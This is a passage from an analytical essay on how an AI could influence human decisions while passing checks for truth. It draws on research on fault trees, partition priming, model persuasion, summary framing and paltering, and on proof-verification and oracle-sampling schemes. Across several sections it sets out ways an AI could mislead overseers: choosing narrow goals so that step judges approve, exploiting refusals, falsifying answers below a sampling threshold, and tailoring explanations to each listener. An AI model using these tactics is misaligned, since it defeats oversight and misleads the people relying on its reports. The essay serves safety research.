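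Other students saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned that the remaining categories probably didn't cover everything. If these students had allowed for the missing branches, their figure for "other" would have risen by the total the full-tree group gave those branches. Slovic and colleagues report that it did not, and they also report a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

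| Who estimated | Missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" should have become | "Other" became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students attributed most of the missing branches' share of failures to the branches that remained. Those who saw the first shortened tree blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% for those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

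Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16%. But the mechanics repaired cars for a living, and they still gave "other" only half the share it should have had. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, so the exact figures are uncertain.

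The remedy depends on why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). To the extent that the last explanation is right, an AI with a good record would make omissions harder to notice, because people would have more reason to trust its list.

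### How many categories

Even a complete list can shift people's estimates, depending on how finely it divides the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each category the analyst offers. They suggest that people start by giving each category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

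Suppose a manager's knowledge supports a 20% chance that fatigue will be the cause if a spar fails, but the manager's estimate falls halfway between 20% and an equal split among the listed causes. With two categories, "fatigue" and "something else", an equal split gives fatigue 50% and the manager says 35%. With ten categories, it gives fatigue 10% and the manager says 15%. If the company pays for a fatigue test whenever the estimate exceeds 25%, the list of categories determines whether the test happens.

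The experimental support is decent for estimates and weak for decisions. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated most of a 2003 study by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich with 603 Americans. The original study compared two ways of wording the same question. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. People who read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter gave the candidate a median 40% chance of success under the first kind of wording and 23% under the second. In the original, 23% of participants also took a risky bet under the first wording and 11% under the second.

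The replication found the effect on most of the estimates, but it was weaker, and there was no consistent support for the effect on bets. So an AI that controls the categories can probably move people's stated probabilities somewhat, but it may not change their choices unless a rule like the company's 25% threshold turns the estimate directly into a decision.

Analysts can partly correct for the bias. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted mix of the support for an event and an equal share, and derives a correction method from the model. In a simple version, an analyst asks the manager separate yes-or-no questions about fatigue, corrosion, and "fatigue or corrosion". If the support is 20%, 30% and 50%, and each answer is halfway between the support and an equal share of 50%, the answers will be 35%, 40%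 and 50%. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 25 points higher. That excess equals the part of each answer that came from the equal share. Subtracting it from 35% leaves 10%, and doubling that, because the support had only half the weight, recovers the original 20%. The method corrects for the number of categories but can't restore a cause that nobody listed.

### Making every premise visible

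One way to address these problems is to require arguments in a format where every premise must be stated. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) does this for reasoning in ordinary language, where a Lean proof is often not feasible. It rewrites an AI's solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. If a step relies on an extra assumption, that assumption has to appear as a new line, and a judge can ask what justifies it.

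Theoria's judges are language models instructed to look for errors, so its approval is weaker than a certificate in the strict sense. On 185 expert-level questions, the system approved 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. The AI that wrote the solutions was right on 83.8% of all 185 questions.

A simpler method did just as well on this measure. Saldivar and Slivinski asked two models to score each whole answer and kept each model's 105 highest-scoring answers, of which 97 and 98 were correct. The format showed an advantage when they planted errors in 95 proofs. The step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 hidden premises, while a judge of the same model reading the whole proof caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted, because those errors are visible in either format.

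This makes uneven division harder to hide, provided that the final line of the argument is the decision itself. If the goal is "the spar is fit for service" and the AI proves only static strength, it needs another line saying that static strength is enough, which a judge can reject. But if the AI sets the goal as "the spar's static strength is adequate", nothing is missing from the argument, and the judges will approve it without considering whether static strength is enough for service.

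Saldivar and Slivinski describe two further errors that do not show up in the states. The argument may misread the problem at the start, for example by taking "at most" to mean "at least", and a word may change its meaning gradually over several steps that are each acceptable. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) partly addresses the second error. Its checking model examines each assertion's proof separately and must reject it if a term has different meanings in different places. The model may rely on a published theorem, but must confirm that each of the theorem's assumptions holds in the case at hand.

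Some premises are accepted openly. When a judge objects to a step, Theoria can add a standard convention of the field as an explicit premise if the convention has a published source and fully answers the objection. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) studied this kind of checking with open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Its strong configuration approved 105 of 300 attempts at graduate-level science questions, and 92 of the 105 were correct. The system recorded the conventions it accepted but did not independently verify them. One was to measure speed in units where the speed of light equals 1. That one is harmless, but "engineers customarily test static strength first" is also a convention, and a hurried reader may not look at the list of premises.

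An AI that divides a problem could also exploit the system's refusals by writing a poor argument for a claim it wants to go without approval. The solver had been right on 58 of the 80 questions where Theoria withheld approval, so a missing approval is only mild evidence against a claim, and the poor argument would not attract much suspicion.

### Asking a person about a few of the parts

Chen and colleagues accept that some sub-questions need human judgement and ask how few of them a person has to answer. They use interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a much weaker verifier by exchanging messages with it. They treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can see.

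The method starts from a fixed description of the computation, including each point where it asks the oracle a question. The AI runs the computation and records every question and answer. It sends the verifier checksums, which are short summaries computed from this list, so that it can't change the answers later. It then proves that the answers lead to the claimed conclusion, and the verifier asks the human a small random sample of the questions to check whether the answers match.

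This works if the computation is *robust*, meaning that the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the conclusion holds with up to 5% of the answers wrong. An AI must then get more than 50 answers wrong to produce a false conclusion. If the human checks 100 at random, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is at most about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. An AI that falsifies fewer than 50 answers is less likely to be caught, but it doesn't change the conclusion.

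Some condition like this is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all, because a random sample of 100 answers out of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of including a single false one.

Their own example shows how demanding this is. A contract is right only if every passage is right, so one bad clause among 1,000 spoils it. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy can make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against honest mistakes but does little against deliberate falsification. If nine lawyers judge each of 1,000 passages, falsifying five of the 9,000 answers is enough to get a bad clause through. To catch a fraction that small, the verifier would have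 to sample about 1,800 answers, which is more work than having one lawyer read the contract once. The method suits conclusions that rest on many small judgements, such as whether at least 80% of the passages are clear, when the true figure is well above 80%. It doesn't suit the spar's six claims, since any one of them can overturn the conclusion.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, even without robustness, one question to the oracle is enough if its answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. They show how to put a database into this form, but human judgement has no obvious formula.

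In both results, whoever writes the description of the computation decides how to divide the problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the method needs an explicit description, fixed at the start. In its alternative, the problem can be divided step by step while two AIs debate, and the verifier can check the most influential sub-questions more often. The rule for combining the answers at each step is still fixed in advance. In either method, if the description of "fit for service" has no question about fatigue, the human is never asked about it.

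The theory also treats the human's answer to each question as the standard of truth. But the students' answers about "other" causes depended on which branches they were shown, so a person's sincere answer to a sub-question may only reflect how someone divided the problem.

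## Explaining a checked result

Suppose the engineers asked a sensible question, divided the problem well and got a proof. The manager who approves the spar doesn't read Lean, so someone still has to explain what the proof means. The AI writes: "The spar stays below its stress limit at maximum load. That was the hardest requirement to meet. Spars that meet it rarely fail in service."

Each sentence adds something different to the formal statement, and a checker could cover only some of it.

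| What the sentence adds | Example | What a checker could cover |
|---|---|---|
| A translation into ordinary words | "Stays below its stress limit at maximum load" | Whether the sentence, turned back into a formal statement, is equivalent to the original |
| A claim about why the result matters | "The hardest requirement to meet" | Facts behind the claim, such as how many designs failed each requirement |
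| A model linking the result to the decision | "Spars that meet it rarely fail in service" | The arithmetic, and how well the model fits past records |

The translation is the easiest to check. A person or another AI could read only the English sentence and write a new formal statement from it, and the first AI would then have to prove that the two statements are equivalent. This would catch the mistake in the example, because the theorem is about a computer simulation of the spar and the sentence is about the spar itself, so the AI could not prove them equivalent.

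A claim that a result is important depends on the manager's priorities as well as on facts, so a checker cannot verify it unless the manager has written those priorities down.

Here, *model* means an account of how likely the evidence would be if the spar were fit, and how likely if it were not. A checker can confirm that a 60% prior and a 70% pass rate among unfit spars give a posterior of 68%, but it can't confirm the 70%. It could also confirm that one model matches past records better than another, but this is weak protection because a false model can match them better than the true one.

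### Two failures, then three successes

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study what they call model persuasion, in which an adviser can only propose a way to interpret the evidence. The adviser cannot change or hide the evidence, or choose it as the prosecutor did.

Their main example is an investor who is deciding whether to back a founder's sixth venture. Everyone knows that the founder's first two ventures failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, a single success probability *θ* governed all of them. The investor starts with no idea what *θ* is and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of this exact record is then

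∫₀¹ (1 − *θ*)² *θ*³ d*θ* = 1/4 − 2/5 + 1/6 = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%.

To get the chance that the sixth venture succeeds, the investor puts one more factor of *θ* into the integral and divides by the first result:

∫₀¹ (1 − *θ*)² *θ*⁴ d*θ* ÷ (1/60) = (1/105) ÷ (1/60) = 4/7 ≈ 57%.

The founder would like a higher figure, and argues that "this time is different". After the second failure, the argument goes, the founder became in effect a new entrepreneur with a new success probability, so only the last three ventures count. Under this model the record has probability

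∫₀¹ (1 − *θ*)² d*θ* × ∫₀¹ *θ*³ d*θ* = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 8.3%,

and the chance that the next venture succeeds is (1/5) ÷ (1/4) = 80%.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that a listener adopts whichever model makes the known facts more likely, much as a statistician does when comparing two hypotheses. Here the facts are five times as likely under the false model, so the investor adopts it and expects 80%. The founder could even attach a Lean proof of both integrals, and every number in the pitch would be correct.

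The false model fits better because the founder chose it after seeing the record. If the failures had come first and third, the founder could have placed the turning point after the third venture, or claimed there was none.

### Fit against movement

An adviser can't make a listener believe just anything, because a model that would change the listener's mind a lot usually fits the data badly. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, Pat believes that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and will invest in one only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The fund Pat is considering had high returns last year. Pat thinks that good funds have high returns in 75% of years and bad ones in 25%. Pat would therefore expect a high return with probability 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35%, and seeing one raises Pat's estimate that the fund is good to 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 43%, which is still too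 low for Pat to invest.

If a greedy broker claims that only good funds ever have high returns, Pat rejects the claim, because it gives a high return a probability of only 20% and Pat's own model explains the facts better. The broker does better by claiming that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time. This model fits as well as Pat's, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that ties go to the adviser. Pat's estimate that the fund is good rises to 0.2 / 0.35 ≈ 57%, and Pat invests.

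If evidence was likely all along, it is no surprise and shouldn't change anyone's mind much. A model that makes the evidence likely therefore leaves beliefs near where they started. This puts a ceiling on what any model can achieve:

posterior ≤ prior / (probability of the evidence under the listener's own model).

For Pat, the ceiling is 57%. If Pat had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the ceiling would have been 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 33%, and no explanation could have persuaded Pat to invest in the fund.

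The same formula applies to the spar. A manager who knows that 70% of unfit spars pass the static test gives a pass a probability of 88%, so the ceiling is 0.6 / 0.88 ≈ 68%. That is the correct posterior, and no explanation of the proof can raise this manager's estimate above it. But a manager who has no idea how often unfit spars pass has no model to compare an explanation with, and accepts whatever model they hear. An AI could raise this manager's estimate to 100% by saying that only fit spars pass. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare such a listener to a patient who needs a doctor to interpret a test result. Most people who receive a formal theorem from an AI are probably more like the second manager.

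### Why more data may not help

More facts can make a listener easier to mislead. Suppose Pat also learns that the fund had low returns the following year. (This extension is not from Schwartzstein and Sunderam.) Under Pat's own model, good and bad funds are equally likely to have a high year followed by a low one, with probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75% in both cases, so Pat's estimate that the fund is good should return to 20%. The broker now claims that good funds always have a high year and then a low one, and bad funds never do. Under the broker's model, the record had a probability of 20%, which is higher than 18.75%. If Pat is willing to consider this odd claim, Pat becomes certain that the fund is good, even though its latest returns were low.

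An honest model that allows for chance fits worse as the record grows, because any particular long record is improbable under it. This raises the ceiling on how far an adviser can mislead. A longer record also gives the adviser more places to claim a turning point. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's coin-flip simulations, an adviser who could say only "ignore everything before this flip" misled listeners more when the record was longer, even though the listeners also knew the true model.

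Facts that allow only one interpretation limit what an adviser can persuade people to believe, and with enough of them persuasion fails. A certificate provides such a fact, but only about the exact statement it certifies. A proof that the spar will survive 50,000 flights in service conditions, if anyone could produce one, would leave little to explain. But two hundred proofs about stress at particular points in a simulation leave the manager's question open to interpretation, and an AI could choose among the explanations consistent with all 200.

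### A different explanation for each listener

An adviser who speaks to people separately can persuade more of them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam add a second investor, Oscar, who believes that 40% of funds are good and that both good and bad funds have high returns in 64% of years. The broker can persuade Oscar by claiming that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 40% of the time. That model fits as well as Oscar's own and raises his estimate of the chance that the fund is good from 40% to 0.4 / 0.64 ≈ 63%.

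The broker can't persuade both Pat and Oscar with one message. Pat would also accept the model meant for Oscar, but it raises Pat's estimate only to 0.2 / 0.52 ≈ 38%. To get Pat to 50%, the broker must claim that bad funds have high returns at most 25% of the time. That claim fits the data worse than Oscar's own model, so Oscar ignores it. If the broker messages each of them privately, both invest. An AI assistant that explains the same certified result to each committee member in a separate conversation has the same advantage.

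### Worse off than with no adviser

Hearing an honest answer left the judge in the prosecutor example no worse off on average, but model persuasion can leave its audience worse off. Suppose the founder's investor can put in $70 and get back $100 if the sixth venture succeeds and nothing if it fails. Without the founder's explanation, the investor would expect to get back $57 and decline. After hearing it, the investor expects to get back $80, invests, and loses $13 on average.

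Under model persuasion, beliefs also need not average out to the prior. An example with only two past ventures shows this. As before, both ventures have the same success probability, every value of that probability is equally likely, and the founder may claim that only the latest venture counts.

| Record | How often it occurs | Estimate without the founder | Estimate with the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
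| Success, success | 1/3 | 75% | 75% |
| Success, failure | 1/6 | 50% | 50% |
| Failure, success | 1/6 | 50% | 67% |
| Failure, failure | 1/3 | 25% | 25% |
| Average | | 50% | 53% |

After a failure and a success, the claim fits the results better than the true model does (1/4 against 1/6) and raises the investor's estimate. After two failures, the founder would like to make the same claim, but it fits worse than the true model (1/4 against 1/3), so the investor rejects it. The founder doesn't make the claim when it would lower the estimate. The investor's estimate therefore rises on average.

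An explanation can also help. Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide its effect on a listener into the gain from replacing a poor interpretation with the true one and the loss from the adviser's departure from the truth. A patient who cannot interpret a test result may be better off with a doctor's slanted account than with none. The loss is clearest for listeners who would have interpreted the evidence correctly on their own.

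### Competing explainers

Hearing from someone on the other side is a natural safeguard, but according to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, competition between explainers tends to neutralise the evidence. By contrast, the truth tends to come out when two prosecutors with different views compete by choosing which evidence to gather.

Suppose one adviser wants the investor to back the founder and a rival wants the opposite. If the first proposes a model that raises the estimate above 50%, the rival can answer that any founder, good or bad, would have had exactly this record. Under that model the record had a probability of 100%, so no other model can fit it better. But a record that any founder would have had gives no information about this one, so the estimate returns to 50%. The first adviser can use the same answer against any attempt to lower the estimate. If the investor will consider any model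 the advisers propose, the only stable outcome is 50%, although the record properly supports 57%.

In the model, jurors in a trial with skilled lawyers on both sides therefore reach the verdict they would have reached without the disputed evidence. Facts that nobody can reinterpret still affect the verdict. If two AIs debated a certified result, the listener would still believe the theorem but might learn nothing about what it implies for the decision.

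The result is weaker when listeners will consider only some models. In a simulation where advisers could argue only about how far back to look, competition moved estimates part of the way to 50%. Speaking first can also be an advantage. If the listener has time to absorb the first speaker's account and adopts it as a new starting point, a prosecutor who speaks first may win a conviction that the defence cannot undo with any later reinterpretation.

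An honest adviser is at a disadvantage in such a contest because the true explanation usually includes some chance, and explanations that include chance fit the record less well. If the honest adviser gives only the true model, a misleading rival can raise a very open-minded investor's estimate to 99% by claiming that only the best sixtieth of founders ever have this record. An adviser who wants the investor to reach the correct estimate can do better by using a false model. One such model leads to the correct 57% and fits the record 29 times better than the true model, and the rival can then raise the estimate only to 76%. An AI designed never to give a false explanation could not use this defence.

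### Advisers and investors in the laboratory

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested this theory with people who played advisers and investors. Both saw the same ten-year record of a made-up company, with each year marked as a success or a failure. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that each chief executive had a fixed probability of success per year. The investors had to estimate the probability under the current chief executive without being told when the change happened or what the probabilities were.

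The adviser sent the investor a story consisting of three numbers: the year of the change and the probabilities of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, others if it was low, and others if it was accurate. The investor did not know which kind of adviser had sent the story. In one version of the experiment, the adviser knew the true numbers, and in another the adviser knew only what the investor knew.

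Only the current chief executive's success probability affected anyone's pay, so the year of the change and the previous chief executive's probability served as the explanation. In Barron and Fries's illustration, the chief executive actually changed in year 6, and the probability of success was 66% before the change and 50% after. An adviser who wants a high estimate says the change came in year 3, which credits the current chief executive with some of the previous one's good years, and reports 33% before and 72% after.

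Investors' estimates moved in the direction their advisers wanted, even when the adviser had no inside knowledge and the investor knew it. Estimates were less accurate when advisers wanted them to be high or low than when advisers wanted them to be accurate. Barron and Fries also varied how well the stories fitted the record, and investors were more likely to believe a story when it fitted better. Advisers who faced a rival story that fitted well made their own stories fit better and their claims less extreme, as the theory predicts.

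In one task, investors saw the true process beside an adviser's story and had to pick the one closer to the truth. They picked the adviser's story 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, so they could not tell the stories from the truth. This doesn't show that the stories persuaded them. The evidence for persuasion is that investors with opposite kinds of adviser gave different estimates.

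The task also favoured the theory. Each story was three numbers about ten coloured dots, so investors had little to judge it by except how well it fit the data. A manager who hears an account of an aircraft spar, by contrast, knows something about aircraft and can ask questions.

### What a wary reader does differently

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a rather trusting listener. This listener cannot think of other models, judges the models offered only by how well they fit the facts, ignores the adviser's interests, and doesn't take into account that the adviser chose the model after seeing those facts.

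A listener who drops the last assumption is much harder to mislead. The founder could have placed a turning point after any of the first four ventures. If all four places are equally likely, the record has an average probability of 3.8%, instead of the 8.3% for the one place the founder picked. The listener should also ask how often founders really change. If it is one in ten, the chance that this founder changed is

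0.1 × 3.8 / (0.1 × 3.8 + 0.9 × 1.7) ≈ 20%,

and the estimate for the sixth venture comes to about 61%, close to the true 57%. If the listener thinks that half of all founders change, the estimate is 70%, so much of the protection depends on knowing how common such changes are. That knowledge comes from other founders' records and not from the story.

Suspicion about the adviser's motives helps less. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider a listener who discounts the fit of any model that serves the adviser's interest. The founder's model fits five times better than the truth, so the listener would still prefer it after any discount up to 80%. A listener suspicious enough to reject it would also reject many true explanations that suit the person giving them.

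Barron and Fries tried to protect investors by telling them what the adviser stood to gain, nudging them, or giving them their own private information. None of these measures moved the average investor closer to the truth. Warnings and labels similarly had only a weak effect on readers who let a chatbot help them choose a book.

Facts that arrive after an explanation test it better than facts the adviser already had, because the adviser could not fit the story to them. Jim Collins's management book *Good to Great* (2001) picked out 11 companies whose shares had beaten the market for 15 years and described what they had done to become great. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the companies' record at the time was 8 times as likely if they had changed as if they had not. Over nearly 20 further years, the same companies did slightly worse than average, and on the longer record the story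 of a change was 25% less likely than no change. Readers who relied on the first calculation were misled about the future even though its statistics were good. The book was still a top-five business bestseller in 2016–2017.

### Two wordings of one fact

Explanations can also change decisions without adding any model. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group saw the programmes described by how many people would be saved, and another saw the same programmes described by how many would die.

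| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 600 people are at risk, one line of arithmetic turns a proof that exactly 200 will survive into a proof that exactly 400 will die, or the reverse, so a checker would accept both statements. Describing the result by survivors instead of deaths raises the probability of choosing the certain option from 0.22 to 0.72. That is a residual influence of 0.50, which is larger than most of the effects in the book experiment.

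The two wordings may not mean quite the same thing. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which leaves the fate of the other 400 open, whereas "400 people will die" sounds final. If so, some of the reversal comes from a reasonable reading of vague English. A formal statement with an equals sign would remove the ambiguity, but only for readers who see it.

An AI that explains a certified result must choose how to word it. It can report that a spar keeps 98% of its strength after 10,000 flights or that it loses 2%, and translating either sentence back into Lean gives an equivalent statement. The wording is most likely to affect the decision when the numbers leave it close, since a manager is unlikely to change their mind because of a phrase when most of the reasons clearly favor one option.

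The reasons in an explanation can matter as much as its conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and then gave them advice on everyday dilemmas from three AI advisers. The first recommended the decision that a participant's values favoured but justified it with a competing value. The second argued from the participant's own values to the opposite decision, and the third matched both the values and the decision. Participants most often preferred to consult the second adviser, choosing it 40% of the time, though this preference weakened when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks. They chose only whom to consult, so the study doesn't show that they would have followed the advice. It suggests that people are willing to listen to an unwelcome recommendation when the adviser justifies it by something they care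 about.

### What language models do when they summarise

An AI can slant an explanation without being told to. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six language models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. This is a broader notion of framing than Tversky and Kahneman's, because a summary that turns a negative review into a neutral one has usually also dropped some content.

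Individual models vary widely around the average. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives figures for four of the models. On product reviews, three of them changed the label about 15% of the time and the fourth 34.5%. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that the newer Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models changed it for 27.8% and 26.5% of reviews, respectively, and for more than 40% of interviews.

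The lower rates of framing change may partly reflect errors by the model that did the labelling. Its labels agreed with reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time in a test on 500 reviews. If it made independent mistakes on 8% of originals and 8% of summaries, at least one of the two labels would be wrong about 15% of the time, which is roughly the rate at which three of the models seemed to change the framing. The mistakes are probably not independent, and some of the disagreements may be due to errors in the star ratings, so labelling errors probably produced fewer spurious changes than this, and they can't explain rates above 40%.

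To find out whether such changes affect decisions, Alessa and colleagues showed people either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or an increase of about 60%. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

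The test had only 70 participants, and the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes of framing, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* All the summaries had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the earlier version's breakdown, only about 4% of each of the four models' review summaries did that. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less likely to buy. The test shows that a badly slanted summary can change what people say they would buy, but the 32-point difference doesn't apply to a typical summary.

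One peer reviewer objected that Alessa and colleagues had not compared the models with human summarisers, who also choose what to emphasise. The researchers agreed but replied that companies use AI summaries on a scale people could never match, so the useful question is whether the AI's errors are acceptable.

In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee made such a comparison for science, checking 4,900 summaries by ten language models against the original texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the evidence, such as a summary that turns "the treatment worked in this group of patients" into "the treatment works". In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries. Most of the models overgeneralised even when asked to be accurate, and the newer models tended to do worse. All the models in both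 studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for the AI systems of late 2026.

A summary can also mislead because of what it summarises. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews give too much weight to fake ones. A summariser looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do. This can happen without anyone slanting the summariser. An AI that submits many similar certified results on one topic could skew a summary that includes them in the same way, since the summariser would treat the topic as a common theme.

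Overgeneralising is the error most likely to affect certified results, because short summaries tend to leave out a theorem's conditions. For example, "In the simulation, at maximum rated load, stress stays below the limit" becomes "the spar is strong enough". Translating the summary back into a formal statement would catch this error, because the new statement would lack the conditions and the proof would not establish it.

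## How much influence passes a check for truth

Even if a checker removed every false sentence from an AI's explanations, the AI could still choose which true ones to include. Nobody has measured how much influence this choice gives the AI when every answer has a formal certificate. The nearest evidence comes from settings with weaker checks, such as fact-checkers on Facebook, a negotiator whose script contained only true sentences, and an AI instructed not to deceive.

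### Headlines that nobody flagged

In early 2021, as the United States began vaccinating people against COVID-19, professional fact-checkers flagged some Facebook links as misinformation. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated in *Science* how much these links had lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and compared this with the effect of unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine.

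Experiments on 18,725 people measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed their intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Headlines with false claims lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. The reliable predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). A headline did not lower intention simply because it was false, notes Iyer (2024) in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*.

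Other participants rated the headlines, and the researchers used these ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links popular on Facebook from January to March 2021. They then combined each link's predicted effect with how many of about 233 million US users had seen it. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the results.

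| | Flagged as misinformation | Unflagged but sceptical of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of one view | Larger | Smaller |
| Change in vaccination intentions per Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The unflagged links had 46 times the effect of the flagged ones, entirely because people saw them more often. Flagged links received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, or about one view for every 27 users. If the effects of separate views add up, the flagged links' effect of 0.05 points per user works out at about 1.3 points per view. With the same effect per view, the unflagged links would have needed roughly 400 million views to reach 2.28 points per user. Their effect per view was smaller, so they must have had more views than that.

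The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after his vaccination. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. According to AAAS's *Studied on social media*, a release from the publisher of *Science*, the headline was accurate, but nothing showed that the vaccine had caused the death, and the framing falsely implied that it had. The article acknowledged the uncertainty, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it. Allen and her co-authors made an exploratory estimate that, without the sceptical content, up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated.

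Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen on a similar case. The most popular Facebook story before the 2020 election reported that someone had found military ballots in the trash, most of them cast for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline did not mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### From Facebook to certificates

The doctor's story resembles the message about the wing spar. An AI could certify the dates of the vaccination and the death, and readers would still infer a false link between them. Implied harm predicted the effect better than falsehood did, so a checker that blocked only false sentences would have left much of the influence in place.

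The 46-fold ratio does not carry over to an AI whose answers are all checked. It compares unflagged content with flagged content, which few people saw, perhaps partly because flagging worked. A checker that blocked every false statement would reduce the flagged side to zero and leave the ratio undefined. The 2.28-point estimate is a better guide because it compares what happened with a baseline in which nobody saw the sceptical links. Even so, it is a prediction about intentions to get vaccinated, and nobody counted actual vaccinations.

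Some of the unflagged stories may also have contained errors, because fact-checkers examine only some links, whereas a proof checker rejects everything that lacks a valid proof. The figure of 2.28 points may therefore overstate the effect of purely true content.

An AI's reach matters as much as its wording. An effect of a point or two would rarely change the decision of a single manager it advises, but a small effect on each user of a widely used assistant could decide a close vote. Such an assistant both writes the message and decides how many people get it, whereas on Facebook, thousands of publishers wrote the headlines, and users and ranking software determined which ones spread.

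### True answers to a direct question

In conversation, a single true sentence can have a much larger effect. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The researchers recruited 80 students to sell a piece of land worth at most $44 million for housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer, who secretly worked for the researchers, planned to develop it commercially but ran a company known for housing.

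Each seller asked whether the buyer would use the land commercially. Some buyers answered truthfully, some lied, and others gave a true reply that didn't answer the question, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before".

| Buyer's reply | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.46 million |
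| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million |

The misleading truth lowered the price by $7.18 million and the lie lowered it by $8.41 million, a difference that could be due to chance. The probability that a seller understood the plan was 0.92 after an honest answer and 0.08 after the misleading truth. This drop of 0.84 is larger than any effect in the sponsored-book experiments.

Sellers trusted the misleading buyers as much as the honest ones until the researchers revealed the plan. Their trust in the misleading buyers then fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale, almost as much as the 2.24-point fall for liars. The penalty therefore depends on discovery, which might take years for a spar that fails by fatigue.

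Other researchers later accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' page about the paper, *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors state that she helped to collect only a survey of executives and had no part in collecting the data for the land experiment. The fourth does not know whether she did.

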